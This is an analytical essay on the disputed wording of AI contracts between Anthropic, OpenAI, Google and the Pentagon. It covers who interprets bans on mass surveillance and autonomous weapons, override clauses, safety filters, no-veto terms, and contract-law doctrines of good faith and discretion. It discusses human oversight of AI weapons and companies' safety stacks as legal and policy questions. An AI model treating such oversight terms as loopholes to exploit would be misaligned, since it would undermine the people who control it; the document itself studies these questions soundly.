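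Anthropic and the Pentagon had a similar dispute over the words "as appropriate". By Under Secretary Michael's account, which thezvi quotes, the Pentagon offered to ensure "appropriate human oversight" and to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw the second phrase as a loophole. If a commander removed the override from a group of drones because the enemy might hijack it, the decision could be sensible, but the promise to keep an override would no longer apply.

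In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei gave a slightly different version, recalling language that seemed to meet Anthropic's terms but included phrases like "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate". The difference matters in law. "As appropriate" does not specify whose opinion counts, so a court could ask whether removing the override was in fact appropriate. "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate" makes the Pentagon's own opinion the test, so a court would ask little more than whether it held that opinion in good faith. Amodei was paraphrasing, so the draft may have contained either version or both.

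Michael told CBS News that the Pentagon had "made some very good concessions". A person familiar with the negotiations told CBS News that the new wording only looked like concessions, because it let the parties set the restrictions aside when they saw fit.

By the last day, the phrase "as appropriate" was probably no longer the main obstacle. Anthropic learned on the morning of 27 February that Hegseth's team was ready to make a key concession on such phrases, according to a report in *The Atlantic* relayed by The Decoder. According to thezvi, the Pentagon would have dropped most uses of "as appropriate" but still insisted on the bulk analysis of Americans' data. Drafting continued after the break. On 4 March, after seeing Anthropic's latest draft, Michael wrote in an email quoted by the District Court, "I think we are very close here."

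### How courts choose between readings

US courts use a fairly standard set of rules to interpret contracts, although they differ on when a judge may look beyond the text. For example, a court could use these rules to decide whether "surveillance" in OpenAI's amendment covers a model's analysis of purchased location data.

Courts normally give a word its ordinary meaning, but they give a technical term its technical meaning when the parties use it within its own field. Carson's lawyer has a real argument for the technical meaning, because the amendment limits the work of a defence department and cites FISA. However, FISA defines "electronic surveillance", a phrase the amendment does not use. In ordinary English, using phone records to work out where people live and whom they meet is surveillance. Peter Asaro, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, goes further in Scientific American, saying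 that any mass data collection an AI looks at is in some sense mass surveillance. That is probably too broad for a court, because it would include a model that estimates rush-hour traffic from anonymous phone data, even though this doesn't involve watching anyone.

Courts also read a contract as a whole and prefer a reading that gives every term some effect. This rule counts strongly against the interception reading, because the amendment expressly mentions "commercially acquired" information, and nobody intercepts a communication by buying a database. The rule is less of a problem for the argument about persistence, because a ban on following people over time with bought data still forbids something, even if it allows a single search. An unpublished definition, or a clause that ranks some terms above others, could reverse either result.

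The parties' conduct under the contract is often persuasive evidence of what they meant. If the Pentagon ran such searches for a year and OpenAI knew and did not object, a court would lean towards the narrow reading. If OpenAI had blocked the searches and the Pentagon had accepted this, the court would lean towards the broad one. A supplier's silence proves little if it cannot see how the customer uses its model.

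Many courts consider outside evidence, such as drafts, emails and public statements, only if the text is still ambiguous. A clause declaring the written contract complete can also exclude earlier promises. OpenAI's announcement supports the broad reading but comes from one party. Like Mulligan's account of "applicable law", it helps mainly if the Pentagon knew how OpenAI understood the words, because courts can hold a party to a meaning it knew the other side attached to them.

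The evidence on that point is mixed. Mulligan wrote that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to obtain or analyse commercial data at scale. Yet The Intercept notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, and that the Pentagon had told a senator its lawyers approved. On 5 March, three days after the amendment, Michael complained to Pirate Wires (2026) that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet, "but I can't do that?" He was talking about Anthropic's terms, but he didn't sound as if he had just agreed to stop using purchased data. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI might understand its own contract differently from the Pentagon.

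Drafts are useful only if everyone knows which text the parties signed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation, and later said it was not final. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. If so, the deletion would help OpenAI argue that the Pentagon had accepted a model that sometimes refuses, whereas the phrase would support the opposite argument if it was in the signed contract.

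When a term remains ambiguous after all this, a court may read it against the party that drafted it. The rule is a weak tie-breaker here because OpenAI says it and the Pentagon worked on the language together. Government contractors must also ask about obvious ambiguities before they sign, and one that did not may lose the benefit of the rule. The rule matters more for a usage policy the supplier wrote alone. In the hiring example above, an employer could use it to argue for a lenient reading of Anthropic's phrase "meaningfully review".

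Together, these rules probably favour OpenAI on the mass analysis of purchased records, unless "consistent with applicable laws" makes the ban depend on the law. They could favour either side on the single search in Tulsa.

### Precise rules and open standards

More precise wording would settle some of these disputes. Lawyers distinguish between a rule, which fixes in advance what is forbidden (driving above 50 km/h), and a standard, which leaves the judgment for later (driving at an unreasonable speed). If a contract forbade the customer to analyse the location records of more than 1,000 Americans in any month, both parties would know what was forbidden, and a filter could count the records. But the agency could get around the limit by dividing the work among several offices, or by buying a broker's finished reports on people's habits, which contain no location records.

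Agencies have long used such relabelling. According to Astral Codex Ten, they call building huge databases "gathering" and use "collecting" only for searching those databases. Under those definitions, Clapper's denial that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans was accurate.

A standard such as "no mass domestic surveillance" is harder to evade by relabelling, but it gives power to whoever decides what counts as "mass". Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* describes a law that let the government obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government told the FISA court that every American's phone records qualified. The Decoder reports that Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, says AI companies keep their usage terms vague on purpose to preserve flexibility for their leaders.

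Precise rules also take a long time to negotiate. Michael told Pirate Wires that he had found 25 pages of things he could not do under the existing terms, and that he spent three months taking Anthropic through possible exceptions. In one scenario, hundreds of drones attack a sleeping base and only an AI-controlled laser can respond in time. He said Anthropic agreed to an exception for that, but he could not "know every exception for a three-million-person department". He proposed allowing every lawful use instead. That removes the need for a list, but it replaces the supplier's standard with another, "lawful", which the Pentagon is the first to apply.

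Drafters often combine the two methods by writing a general ban and adding definitions and examples. The amendment does this when it says "including" and mentions commercially acquired information. A further sentence could rule out most of Carson's hostile reading by stating that surveillance includes any analysis of information about identifiable people, from any source, in one search or many. That sentence would forbid the Tulsa search, but it would also forbid a routine check that a contractor's employee still lives at the address on file, and the parties would have to start writing exceptions again.

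## Who decides whether a use is forbidden

When a restriction uses a word such as "mass" or "appropriate", someone has to decide later what the word covers. Interpretive authority is the power to make that decision, and usually more than one person shares it. One person interprets the word while the use is under way and decides whether the work continues. If the parties end up in a dispute, someone else, typically a judge or an arbitrator, may make the final interpretation. The result also depends on how much that person must defer to the earlier interpretation.

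A Pentagon lawyer might decide that a single search for every phone near the mosque in Tulsa is not "tracking", and an analyst might run it the same day. If OpenAI finds out and brings a claim, a judge may disagree with the lawyer two years later. If the test is whether the search was tracking, the judge decides that independently. But if the test is whether the Pentagon reasonably thought it was not, the judge may rule for the Pentagon even if they think it was wrong.

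Disputes between a supplier and a customer are usually over uses that the supplier thinks a ban covers but the customer doesn't. These uses go ahead during the dispute if the customer interprets the ban first, and stop if the supplier does and has some means of enforcing its interpretation. Whoever makes the final decision can award money or forbid a repetition, but cannot undo a search or restore the chance to carry out an operation that was missed.

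Whoever controls the system is often the first to decide what a restriction means. Anthropic wrote the two bans in its Pentagon policy but could not see the prompts, so in practice Pentagon staff were the first to decide what "mass surveillance of Americans" meant.

### Ways to assign the decision

| Who decides | Example | What happens during a disagreement | What a judge would probably ask later |
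|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Anthropic's general usage policy | The supplier can cut off access | Whether the supplier really suspected a violation |
| The customer | "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate", as Amodei recalled a draft | The use continues | Whether the customer honestly held its view |
| A joint body | None in the published Pentagon terms | It depends on the rule for a deadlock | Whether the body kept to its own procedure |
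| An outsider | An arbitrator or a named expert | It depends on whether the contract pauses the use | Very little, if the parties agreed to accept the answer |
| Nobody named | The clauses OpenAI published | Whoever controls the system carries on | What the term means |

General usage policies tend to favour the supplier. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user because "we suspect that you may have violated" its policy, so it does not have to show a violation. In the hiring example, the employer can decide that approving rejections in a batch is a meaningful review, but it could lose access in the middle of a recruitment round if Anthropic suspects otherwise. Anthropic also decides which users get adjusted safeguards for certain cybersecurity and life sciences work. The exception for government customers also depends on whether the tailored restrictions are adequate "in Anthropic's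 judgment".

Government customers have resented this arrangement. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relayed a report by the news site Semafor that Anthropic's limits on surveillance had caused problems for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The policy at the time banned tracking a person's location or communications without their consent. A warrant gives police legal permission but not the person's consent, so it would not have satisfied the policy.

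By contrast, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that, according to Tillipman, would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The supplier could then no longer rely on its own judgment, even if it had built that judgment into the model, and the agency would decide first whether a request was lawful.

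The Pentagon has planned a working group of its own officials and leaders from AI labs and cloud providers. OpenAI describes it as a forum for "ongoing dialogue", and OpenAI's announcement gives the group no power to rule on any use. A joint body with that power would need a way to break ties. Companies that develop drugs together often set up joint committees but give one partner the casting vote, so that partner decides when the two sides disagree.

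OpenAI's published clauses don't specify who interprets them. Pentagon staff therefore interpret the contract first when they decide what to ask the model, and OpenAI does so first when a filter blocks their request. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful use, and the published clauses don't settle this. Altman told employees in early March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He also hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Tillipman takes this to mean the government tolerates the stack but is not bound by it.

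OpenAI could also end the contract over a breach, but it would have to act on its own reading of the terms. If a court later found that the contract allowed the use, OpenAI might be liable for ending it wrongfully.

### Google's agreement of April 2026

Google's agreement combines a fairly broad ban with a term that denies Google control over the decisions the ban is about. The text is not public. The news site The Information described it on the basis of one source, and Reuters could not verify the report, as the account in The Jerusalem Post notes. The reported terms on use are these:

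- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The parties agree that the system is not meant for two purposes and "should not be used for" them. One is domestic mass surveillance, and the other is autonomous weapons, "including target selection". The sentence ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control".
- The agreement does not give Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".
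- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

A Google spokesperson called the deal an extension of a November agreement, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The article quotes the ban without the words "should not be used for", so the reported wording is not quite certain.

The ban is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because the words "including target selection" could cover a model that picks targets for a weapon that a human fires. Directive 3000.09 arguably doesn't cover that use. The ban is weak in other respects. Drafters usually write "shall not" or "will not" to impose a duty, and "should not" can be read as advice, although "the parties agree" suggests a firmer commitment. The phrase about human oversight may also qualify both uses, in which case an agency could run mass surveillance of Americans as long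 as an officer supervised it properly.

The no-veto term matters more than any of these details. Suppose Google's model ranks targets and an officer approves two hundred of them in an hour. Google thinks this is too fast to count as appropriate oversight. The Pentagon replies that the oversight is appropriate and that no law forbids the practice. Even if Google has the better reading of the ban, the agreement gives it no right to stop the strikes. The no-veto term protects only "lawful" decisions, so it would not cover an illegal practice, but the law would already forbid that practice without the agreement.

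The ban's wording covers every use in R, including the lawful ones (R ∩ L). Google could have a right to stop at most the unlawful ones (R \ L), which are all that a legality-conditioned ban forbids, and the Pentagon is the first to judge which uses are lawful.

Google might still have blocked some lawful uses with its filters, but it has to help adjust the filters on request. Axios contrasts this with OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safeguards. The reports don't make clear whether Google could refuse a particular change.

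Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The Decoder reports that legal experts also thought the safety clauses had no force. Turner is right about the veto, but the reported text still leaves Google slight recourse, because denying it a veto does not rule out consequences for a breach. Google could perhaps claim afterwards that the Pentagon had broken the agreement, or cite the ban if it declined to renew, though neither step would stop a use that was under way.

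A supplier that has no say over individual uses can still decide whether to sell at all. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson said the company supports government work in areas such as logistics, translation and fleet maintenance, none of which would raise a question under the ban. But classified networks are also used for mission planning and weapons targeting, and more than 600 employees had urged Google to "reject any classified workloads" as the only sure way to avoid contributing to harm from such uses.

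### Tillipman's argument about framing

Nobody has reported a no-veto term in OpenAI's agreement, but Tillipman argues that the agreement's wording gives the Pentagon much the same power as such a term would, only less obviously. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted similar limits, and in Tillipman's view they differed largely in how they framed them. Anthropic reportedly wanted to name the forbidden uses and keep the power to enforce the bans. OpenAI defined its limits by reference to statutes, executive orders and Pentagon policy. Government lawyers routinely interpret those texts, so a supplier that ties a limit to them lets the government decide what the limit means.

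Timing also puts the supplier at a disadvantage. Under an any-lawful-use clause, Tillipman writes, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". The two sides may agree today about where FISA applies, but the government can later change its mind. The supplier can then start a dispute, which may end months or years after the use it objected to. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk that a supplier would disable the system during an operation.

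The argument is persuasive about who interprets a rule first, but less so about who interprets it last. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts reviewing an agency's actions must decide for themselves what a statute means, so judges do not have to accept the Pentagon's reading. They may give more weight to an agency's reading of its own unclear regulations, and they would probably hesitate to overrule the Pentagon on the meaning of its own weapons directive. Tillipman's point is therefore stronger for Directive 3000.09 than for FISA, though few disputes about secret surveillance reach a judge.

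When a restriction refers to the law, it is also harder for the supplier to object to a use. Under a ban like Anthropic's, the supplier only has to say that the customer has broken a promise. Under OpenAI's clauses, the supplier may have to accuse the Pentagon of breaking the law, perhaps without having seen the classified legal opinion the Pentagon is relying on.

However, a restriction can name the forbidden use without making the supplier its interpreter. Someone still has to decide what counts as "mass surveillance", and under Anthropic's policy that was first the user. A contract could also refer to FISA and appoint an arbitrator to decide what FISA requires. Whether a restriction names a use or cites a law affects which texts people argue about and who seems best qualified to interpret them, but a separate clause can give the decision to someone else.

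### Whether the government or the supplier should decide

The main argument for letting the government decide is that the people who set the terms of war should be accountable to the public. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Officials answer to Congress and, through the president, to voters. They also have intelligence about threats that a supplier may never see.

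There is also a practical argument against letting the AI company decide, because a base under drone attack cannot wait for the company to approve an exception. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Sharon Swingle, a Justice Department lawyer, told an appeals court in May that the military feared "an operational veto" and red lines inside the software "that the government isn't aware of". Under Secretary Michael gave an example in a court declaration, saying Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line.

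The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is accurate, the role came from Anthropic's willingness to make exceptions. A supplier that grants exceptions on request has to decide each case, which it would not have to do under a ban without exceptions. The parties can avoid this by writing the exceptions down beforehand, as Michael says they did for the AI-controlled laser, though he found that process endless.

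Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic took no known action to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection. The complaint suggests that some officials saw even a question from a supplier as interference.

Anthropic's supporters can answer that a seller may limit what it sells and a buyer may go elsewhere. The District Court noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier, and that Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. On this view, Anthropic was not vetoing any operation, because the Pentagon could still build a fully autonomous weapon with another company's model. This argument depends on another model of similar quality being available, since a refusal looks more like a veto when it comes from a supplier that is far ahead.

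Suppliers also know their models' faults. In an email of 15 January 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon about its operations. This is a good reason to listen to the supplier about autonomous weapons, where the main objection is unreliability. But the Pentagon and outside cloud providers have expertise too, since they test each new Claude model before the Pentagon uses it. The argument is weaker for surveillance, because Amodei objected mainly to gaps in the law, and elected officials have a better claim than an AI company to decide how to fill them.

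A supplier also gains very little from a limit that the other side defines. If the Pentagon has final authority over what "mass surveillance" means, it can decide that nothing it does is mass surveillance. Contract law puts some limits on this authority, but within them the ban applies only when the Pentagon agrees that it does.

The two sides are partly talking about different moments, before an operation and after it. The danger of waiting for a phone call is a reason to let the Pentagon interpret the terms first, but not to give it the final decision too. A contract could let every operation go ahead on the Pentagon's reading, then have an arbitrator with a security clearance decide whether the ban covered it and whether the Pentagon may do it again. Anthropic's position was already close to letting operations go ahead this way, because it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model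 that the Pentagon had deployed. Thayer might object that nobody elected the arbitrator either, but governments routinely let outsiders settle what their contracts mean.

Judges have disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon's judgment here. In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The District Court set aside one designation in August and wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which rests on a statute that defines risk differently. The appeals court said that national security assessments called for "more deference", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology industry group.

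The majority judged Anthropic by its actions, holding that the statute required no hostile motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that on the majority's reading, a contractor counts as a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considers unreasonable. If she is right, a supplier that insists on deciding what its own ban means, and can act on its decision, gives the Pentagon a legal ground for excluding it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

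## How contract law limits a party's discretion

A discretionary term leaves a decision to one party's judgment. Anthropic may cut off a user it suspects of a violation, and under the draft, as Amodei recalled it, the Pentagon could have set aside a restriction whenever it deemed that appropriate. Neither term requires the deciding party to be right, but a judge can still ask whether that party decided honestly and, under some wordings, whether its conclusion was reasonable.

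How far a judge will limit a party's discretion also depends on which law governs the contract. One state's law usually governs a contract between US companies, while federal law governs contracts with the US government. Judges in both systems often consult the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that the American Law Institute published in 1981. Its rules are not binding unless a court adopts them.

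### Illusory promises

If a customer promises not to use a model for mass surveillance "unless the customer wishes to", it has promised nothing, because it can still do whatever it would have done anyway. Lawyers call this an illusory promise. A contract needs consideration, which is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. Under § 77 of the Restatement, a promise generally does not count as consideration if it lets the promisor choose between alternatives and one of them would not be consideration on its own. Here the customer can choose to refrain from surveillance, which the supplier values, or to conduct it, which gives the supplier nothing.

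The rule makes an exception if events may remove the worthless option before the promisor chooses. A promise to refrain "unless Congress authorises it" is therefore real, since the customer does not control Congress. A promise to refrain "unless Department policy permits it" is weaker when the customer is the Pentagon, but it is probably not illusory, because officials would have to go through a process to change the policy.

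An illusory restriction seldom invalidates a whole AI contract, because the customer has also promised to pay. But the restriction itself gives the supplier no enforceable right.

Judges dislike this result and often avoid it by assuming that the parties meant the choice to be made honestly. *Third Story Music, Inc. v. Waits* (Epstein, 1995), a California appeal decision, gives two examples. One contract let a bank set its fee for bounced cheques, and another let a buyer of sugar beets set the price it would pay. Read literally, these terms allowed the bank to charge anything and the buyer to pay almost nothing. In both cases the California Supreme Court held that the party had to choose the figure in good faith, which made the agreement enforceable.

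### Good faith and satisfaction clauses

Under § 205 of the Restatement, every contract imposes a duty of good faith and fair dealing on both parties when they perform or enforce it. The comment describes good faith as faithfulness to "an agreed common purpose" and to what the other party could justifiably expect. It lists typical kinds of bad faith, such as evading the spirit of the deal or abusing a power to specify its terms.

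The duty of good faith and fair dealing is narrower than it sounds. In the Delaware decision *Miller v. HCP & Company*, Glasscock (2018) calls the word "fair" something of a misnomer, since it only means acting consistently with the contract's terms and purpose. If a contract permits all lawful uses, a supplier cannot rely on good faith to stop a lawful use it finds repugnant. The duty is more useful when the parties have agreed on a limit and left one of them to apply it.

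Satisfaction clauses are a common way to give a party discretion. A customer might agree to pay for a system only if it is satisfied with the results, or a supplier might agree to loosen its restrictions only if it is satisfied with the customer's safeguards. One of two tests may limit this discretion. Under the honest test, the party may refuse if it is genuinely dissatisfied, however odd its reasons. Under the reasonable test, it may refuse only if a reasonable person in its position would also have been dissatisfied.

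Under Section 228, the reasonable test is preferred where practicable, so courts use it for matters such as mechanical fitness and commercial quality, and use the honest test for matters of taste, such as a portrait. In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), the contract for the aluminium walls of a General Motors plant made the owner's decision on "artistic effect" final. The owner's representative rejected the walls because their finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. A federal appeals court applied the reasonable test because the parties were building an ordinary factory and probably did not mean to let the owner reject good work on aesthetic grounds.

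It is hard to say which test suits a judgment about surveillance. The reasonable test would fit a technical question that an expert can answer, such as whether a filter blocks 99 per cent of forbidden requests. But deciding whether a customer's project is too intrusive is partly a moral judgment, and a supplier could argue that its own honest view should be enough. A drafter can avoid the argument by writing "reasonably satisfied" or "satisfied in its sole judgment".

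Even the honest test limits a party's discretion. The film director Sondra Locke had a development deal with Warner Bros., which Clint Eastwood had arranged to settle a lawsuit after their relationship ended. Warner could turn down any project it disliked. But according to LexPlug's *Locke v. Warner Bros., Inc*, a summary of the 1997 California decision, Warner would breach the duty of good faith if it decided beforehand to reject all her proposals without considering their merits, even if it paid her everything the contract promised.

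### Burton's theory of recaptured opportunities

Steven Burton, a law professor, defined bad faith more precisely in a 1980 article, *Breach of Contract and the Common Law Duty to Perform in Good Faith*. In his theory, a party acts in bad faith when it uses its discretion under a contract to recapture an opportunity it gave up by signing. For example, a bakery that agrees to buy all the flour it needs from one mill gives up the chance to buy from a cheaper one, but it still decides how much flour it needs. It would act in bad faith if it used that discretion to regain the chance to buy from a cheaper mill.

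If the bakery halves its order because fewer people are buying bread, it acts in good faith, since both parties expected its needs to vary. If it halves its order to buy the rest of its flour from a rival mill that has cut prices, it is taking back the chance to shop around that it gave up in the contract. The mill receives the same smaller order in both cases, so a judge has to look at the bakery's reason.

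The same analysis can show when a customer abuses its power to interpret a usage restriction. Suppose an agency accepts a ban on mass surveillance, with a clause that lets the agency decide what the term covers. By signing, it gave up some uses of the model. If it later decides, because it wants the results, that surveillance of two million people is not "mass" surveillance, it is taking back what it gave up. But if the contract bans only unlawful surveillance, the agency never gave up lawful surveillance, and Burton's theory would not stop the agency from pursuing it.

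Under Burton's theory, a judge must know what a party gave up before deciding whether it took it back. When the parties disagree about what was given up, the theory does not settle the dispute. Robert Summers, whose earlier work had influenced § 205, objected in 1982 that Burton's formula gave judges little practical help. He preferred to define good faith by the kinds of bad faith it rules out. The theory also does not easily explain conduct that harms the other side out of spite and recaptures nothing. Even so, it helps a judge decide which evidence matters, such as by showing why emails about an agency's reasons for redefining "mass" are more useful than a dictionary.

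### "Sole discretion" in New York, California and Delaware

Drafters who want to keep judges out often give a party "sole discretion". The phrase has different effects in different states.

New York's leading case concerns Brian Dalton, who took the SAT, a university entrance test, twice in 1991 and improved his score by 410 points. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the test, compared the handwriting on his answer sheets and suspected that someone else had taken the second test for him. Dalton had agreed that ETS could cancel a score if it "believes that there is reason to question" its validity, and ETS had offered candidates the option of sending more information. He sent evidence that he had been ill during the first test, along with statements from a supervisor and two students who had seen him at the second. ETS did not consider this evidence because board members thought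 his presence in the room was irrelevant to the question of handwriting.

In *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), New York's highest court held that ETS had broken its contract with Dalton by refusing to consider evidence it had invited him to submit. A party with discretion must not use it "arbitrarily or irrationally", but ETS had failed before it judged the evidence. The court did not order ETS to release Dalton's score, because ETS had never promised to release scores it believed invalid. Dalton won only the right to have ETS consider his evidence in good faith. If ETS had considered the evidence and rejected it, the court would have left that decision alone unless it was arbitrary or irrational.

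The contract in *Dalton* did not contain the words "sole discretion", and New York's lower courts later disagreed about what those words do. The state's highest court settled the point by four votes to three in May 2026, in a dispute over a Manhattan skyscraper. A lender sold part of its loan, worth $25 million, to another firm, which sent a notice of default two days later and then took over the owners' shares. An investor lost all of the $65 million it had put into the building, and alleged that the lender had made the sale as part of a secret deal to take the investor's stake.

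The lower court had dismissed the investor's claim because the lender could sell the loan in its sole discretion. Chief Judge Wilson reinstated the claim in *111 West 57th Investment LLC v. 111 W57 Mezz Investor LLC*, holding that sole discretion does not free a party from the duty of good faith. He gave the example of a housing authority that lets a painter choose any colours except black, brown and orange. A painter who covers the walls with obscene words in green has used a permitted colour but still breached the contract. The court decided only that the case could continue, so the investor has yet to prove its allegations.

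Even the dissenting judges agreed that "sole discretion" does not settle the matter. They objected that the parties had negotiated a list of firms that could not buy the loan, and that this buyer was not on it. West, in *Is New York ‘Reimagining’ the Implied Covenant of Good Faith*, also thinks the majority went too far. He would ask whether both sides would have said "Oh, of course" if a bystander had suggested the missing term during negotiations. He doubts that the lender would have. An AI supplier would struggle to meet this test if it argued for an implied ban on analysing purchased data after its customer had rejected an express one.

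In the New York decision, Chief Judge Wilson left in place a rule that exempts a party's right to end a contract in its sole discretion from the duty of good faith. But he also cited a decision about a lease that the defendant could end only after determining that a certain condition was met. The defendant had to make that determination in good faith.

California courts are more willing to take such words literally. Justice Epstein decided a case about recordings the singer Tom Waits made from 1972 to 1983. Third Story Music, which owned them, had sold Warner the right to market them "or at our election refrain". In 1993 another label wanted to license four of the songs. Warner had no objection but insisted that Waits approve, and he refused. Third Story sued, arguing that Warner had not used its discretion in good faith.

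Justice Epstein called the clause, taken alone, "a textbook example of an illusory promise". But Warner had also promised Third Story a minimum payment, which made the contract enforceable without any added duty. Third Story lost because the court held that judges should not imply a duty that directly contradicts an express grant of discretion unless the contract would otherwise be illusory. AI customers pay for their access, so few AI contracts would need an implied duty to be enforceable.

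Some discretionary clauses in California are still open to challenge. Two years later, the court in *Locke* distinguished *Third Story* because Warner had only a power to judge Locke's projects, not an express right to refrain from working with her. A supplier's right to "suspend at our election" resembles the clause in *Third Story*, while a right to decide whether a customer's project counts as surveillance is closer to the one in *Locke*. The difference could matter in practice because Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms have both specified California law.

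A Delaware judge asks whether the contract leaves a gap and, if so, how the parties would have filled it. *Miller v. HCP* concerned the sale of a company called Trumpet. An investment group controlled four of the seven seats on Trumpet's board. The group was entitled to most of the first $30 million from any sale but nothing from the next several million, so it had little reason to seek a high price. The board had "sole discretion" over the manner of a sale, provided the buyer was independent. It sold the company for $43 million without a full auction, although another firm had suggested a value of $50 million to $60 million. A co-founder, who received very little from the sale, argued that good faith required an auction.

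Vice Chancellor Glasscock dismissed the case. The conflict of interest was obvious from the contract, and the parties had dealt with it by requiring an independent buyer, so he saw no gap in the contract to fill. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Miller, et al. v. HCP Trumpet Investments, LLC, et al* (2018) affirmed the dismissal but rejected part of his reasoning, holding that the words "sole discretion" did not by themselves free the board from the duty of good faith. The co-founder lost because he had argued for a general duty to hold an auction instead of alleging particular acts of bad faith.

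The court also pointed to wording that would limit the duty of good faith further. A contract can let a party "consider only such interests and factors as it desires, including its own interests", and state that it need not consider anyone else's. A customer with that clause would have a stronger defence than one with sole discretion alone, since it could put its own needs first when deciding what "surveillance" meant.

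### England and Canada

English law has no general duty of good faith, but English judges often imply a narrower duty when a contract gives one party discretion. The UK Supreme Court's *Braganza v BP Shipping Ltd* (2015) concerned an engineer who disappeared from an oil tanker in the Atlantic. His contract entitled his widow to a death benefit unless, "in the opinion of the Company or its insurers", the death resulted from his own wilful act. A BP manager concluded that he had killed himself and refused to pay, relying on an internal report that BP had commissioned to see whether its safety systems could be improved.

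The widow won by three votes to two. A decision of this kind must be rational, honest and consistent with the contract's purpose, and a judge may examine both the outcome and how the party reached it. The majority held that suicide is so improbable that BP needed strong evidence, and that the manager had never considered this. BP lost because of how it had formed its opinion. Nobody had shown that the opinion was wrong, and the trial judge had been unable to say how the engineer died. A supplier could make the same mistake if it banned a customer because of an automated flag that its engineers had designed for tuning filters.

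A requirement to act rationally is easier to meet than a requirement to act reasonably, and a decision that most people would consider wrong can still meet it. *Rationality Reasonableness and Abuse* (St John's Chambers, 2018) quotes Lord Sumption, who describes reasonableness as an external standard for the result of someone's thinking. Rationality, he says, concerns the thinking itself, and requires good faith and "some logical connection between the evidence and the ostensible reasons".

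Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on* reports that *Braganza* has had less influence on commercial contracts than many lawyers expected. Judges have been reluctant to examine how experienced companies make decisions, and they do not apply the duty to an "absolute right". For example, a bank that can call in a loan on three months' notice does not need a good reason to do so. A discretion involves assessing something or choosing among options with both parties' interests in mind. It is often unclear whether a contract term gives a discretion or an absolute right.

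The leading case on that line is *Mid Essex Hospital Services NHS Trust v Compass Group* (2013), in which a hospital trust could give its caterer penalty points for poor service and deduct money from the monthly payments. The Caterer's *Judge says Mid Essex Hospital Services made ‘patently absurd' deductions* reported that the trust tried to deduct £84,550 for a day-old chocolate mousse and £46,320 for a box of out-of-date ketchup sachets. The High Court held that the trust had breached an express duty to cooperate in good faith and an implied duty not to use its discretion arbitrarily.

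The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned that judgment, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Articles of good faith*. Building Law Monthly's *The meaning of good faith and material breach* explains that the express duty applied to only two specific matters. The court also declined to imply a duty not to act arbitrarily, because the contract had a formula for the points and deductions, and the trust only had to choose whether to claim what the formula allowed. If the trust claimed too much, the caterer could object under the formula itself, without an implied duty. RPC's *Court of Appeal's opinion on good faith clauses* adds that Lord Justice Jackson thought a public body serving vulnerable patients could not be criticised for making the full deduction.

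If a usage policy fixed a penalty for every forbidden prompt, an English court would probably let the supplier impose it even for a trivial breach but decide for itself whether there had been a breach.

Under Canadian law, the limits on a party's discretion depend on the purpose for which the contract granted it. In *Wastech Services v. Greater Vancouver Sewerage and Drainage District* (2021), a company transported waste under a long-term contract, and the district had "absolute discretion" to decide which sites received it. The company earned more on longer trips. In 2011 the district sent more waste to a nearby site, and the company made a profit of about 4 per cent, below its target of 11 per cent. The contract did not guarantee the target in any particular year.

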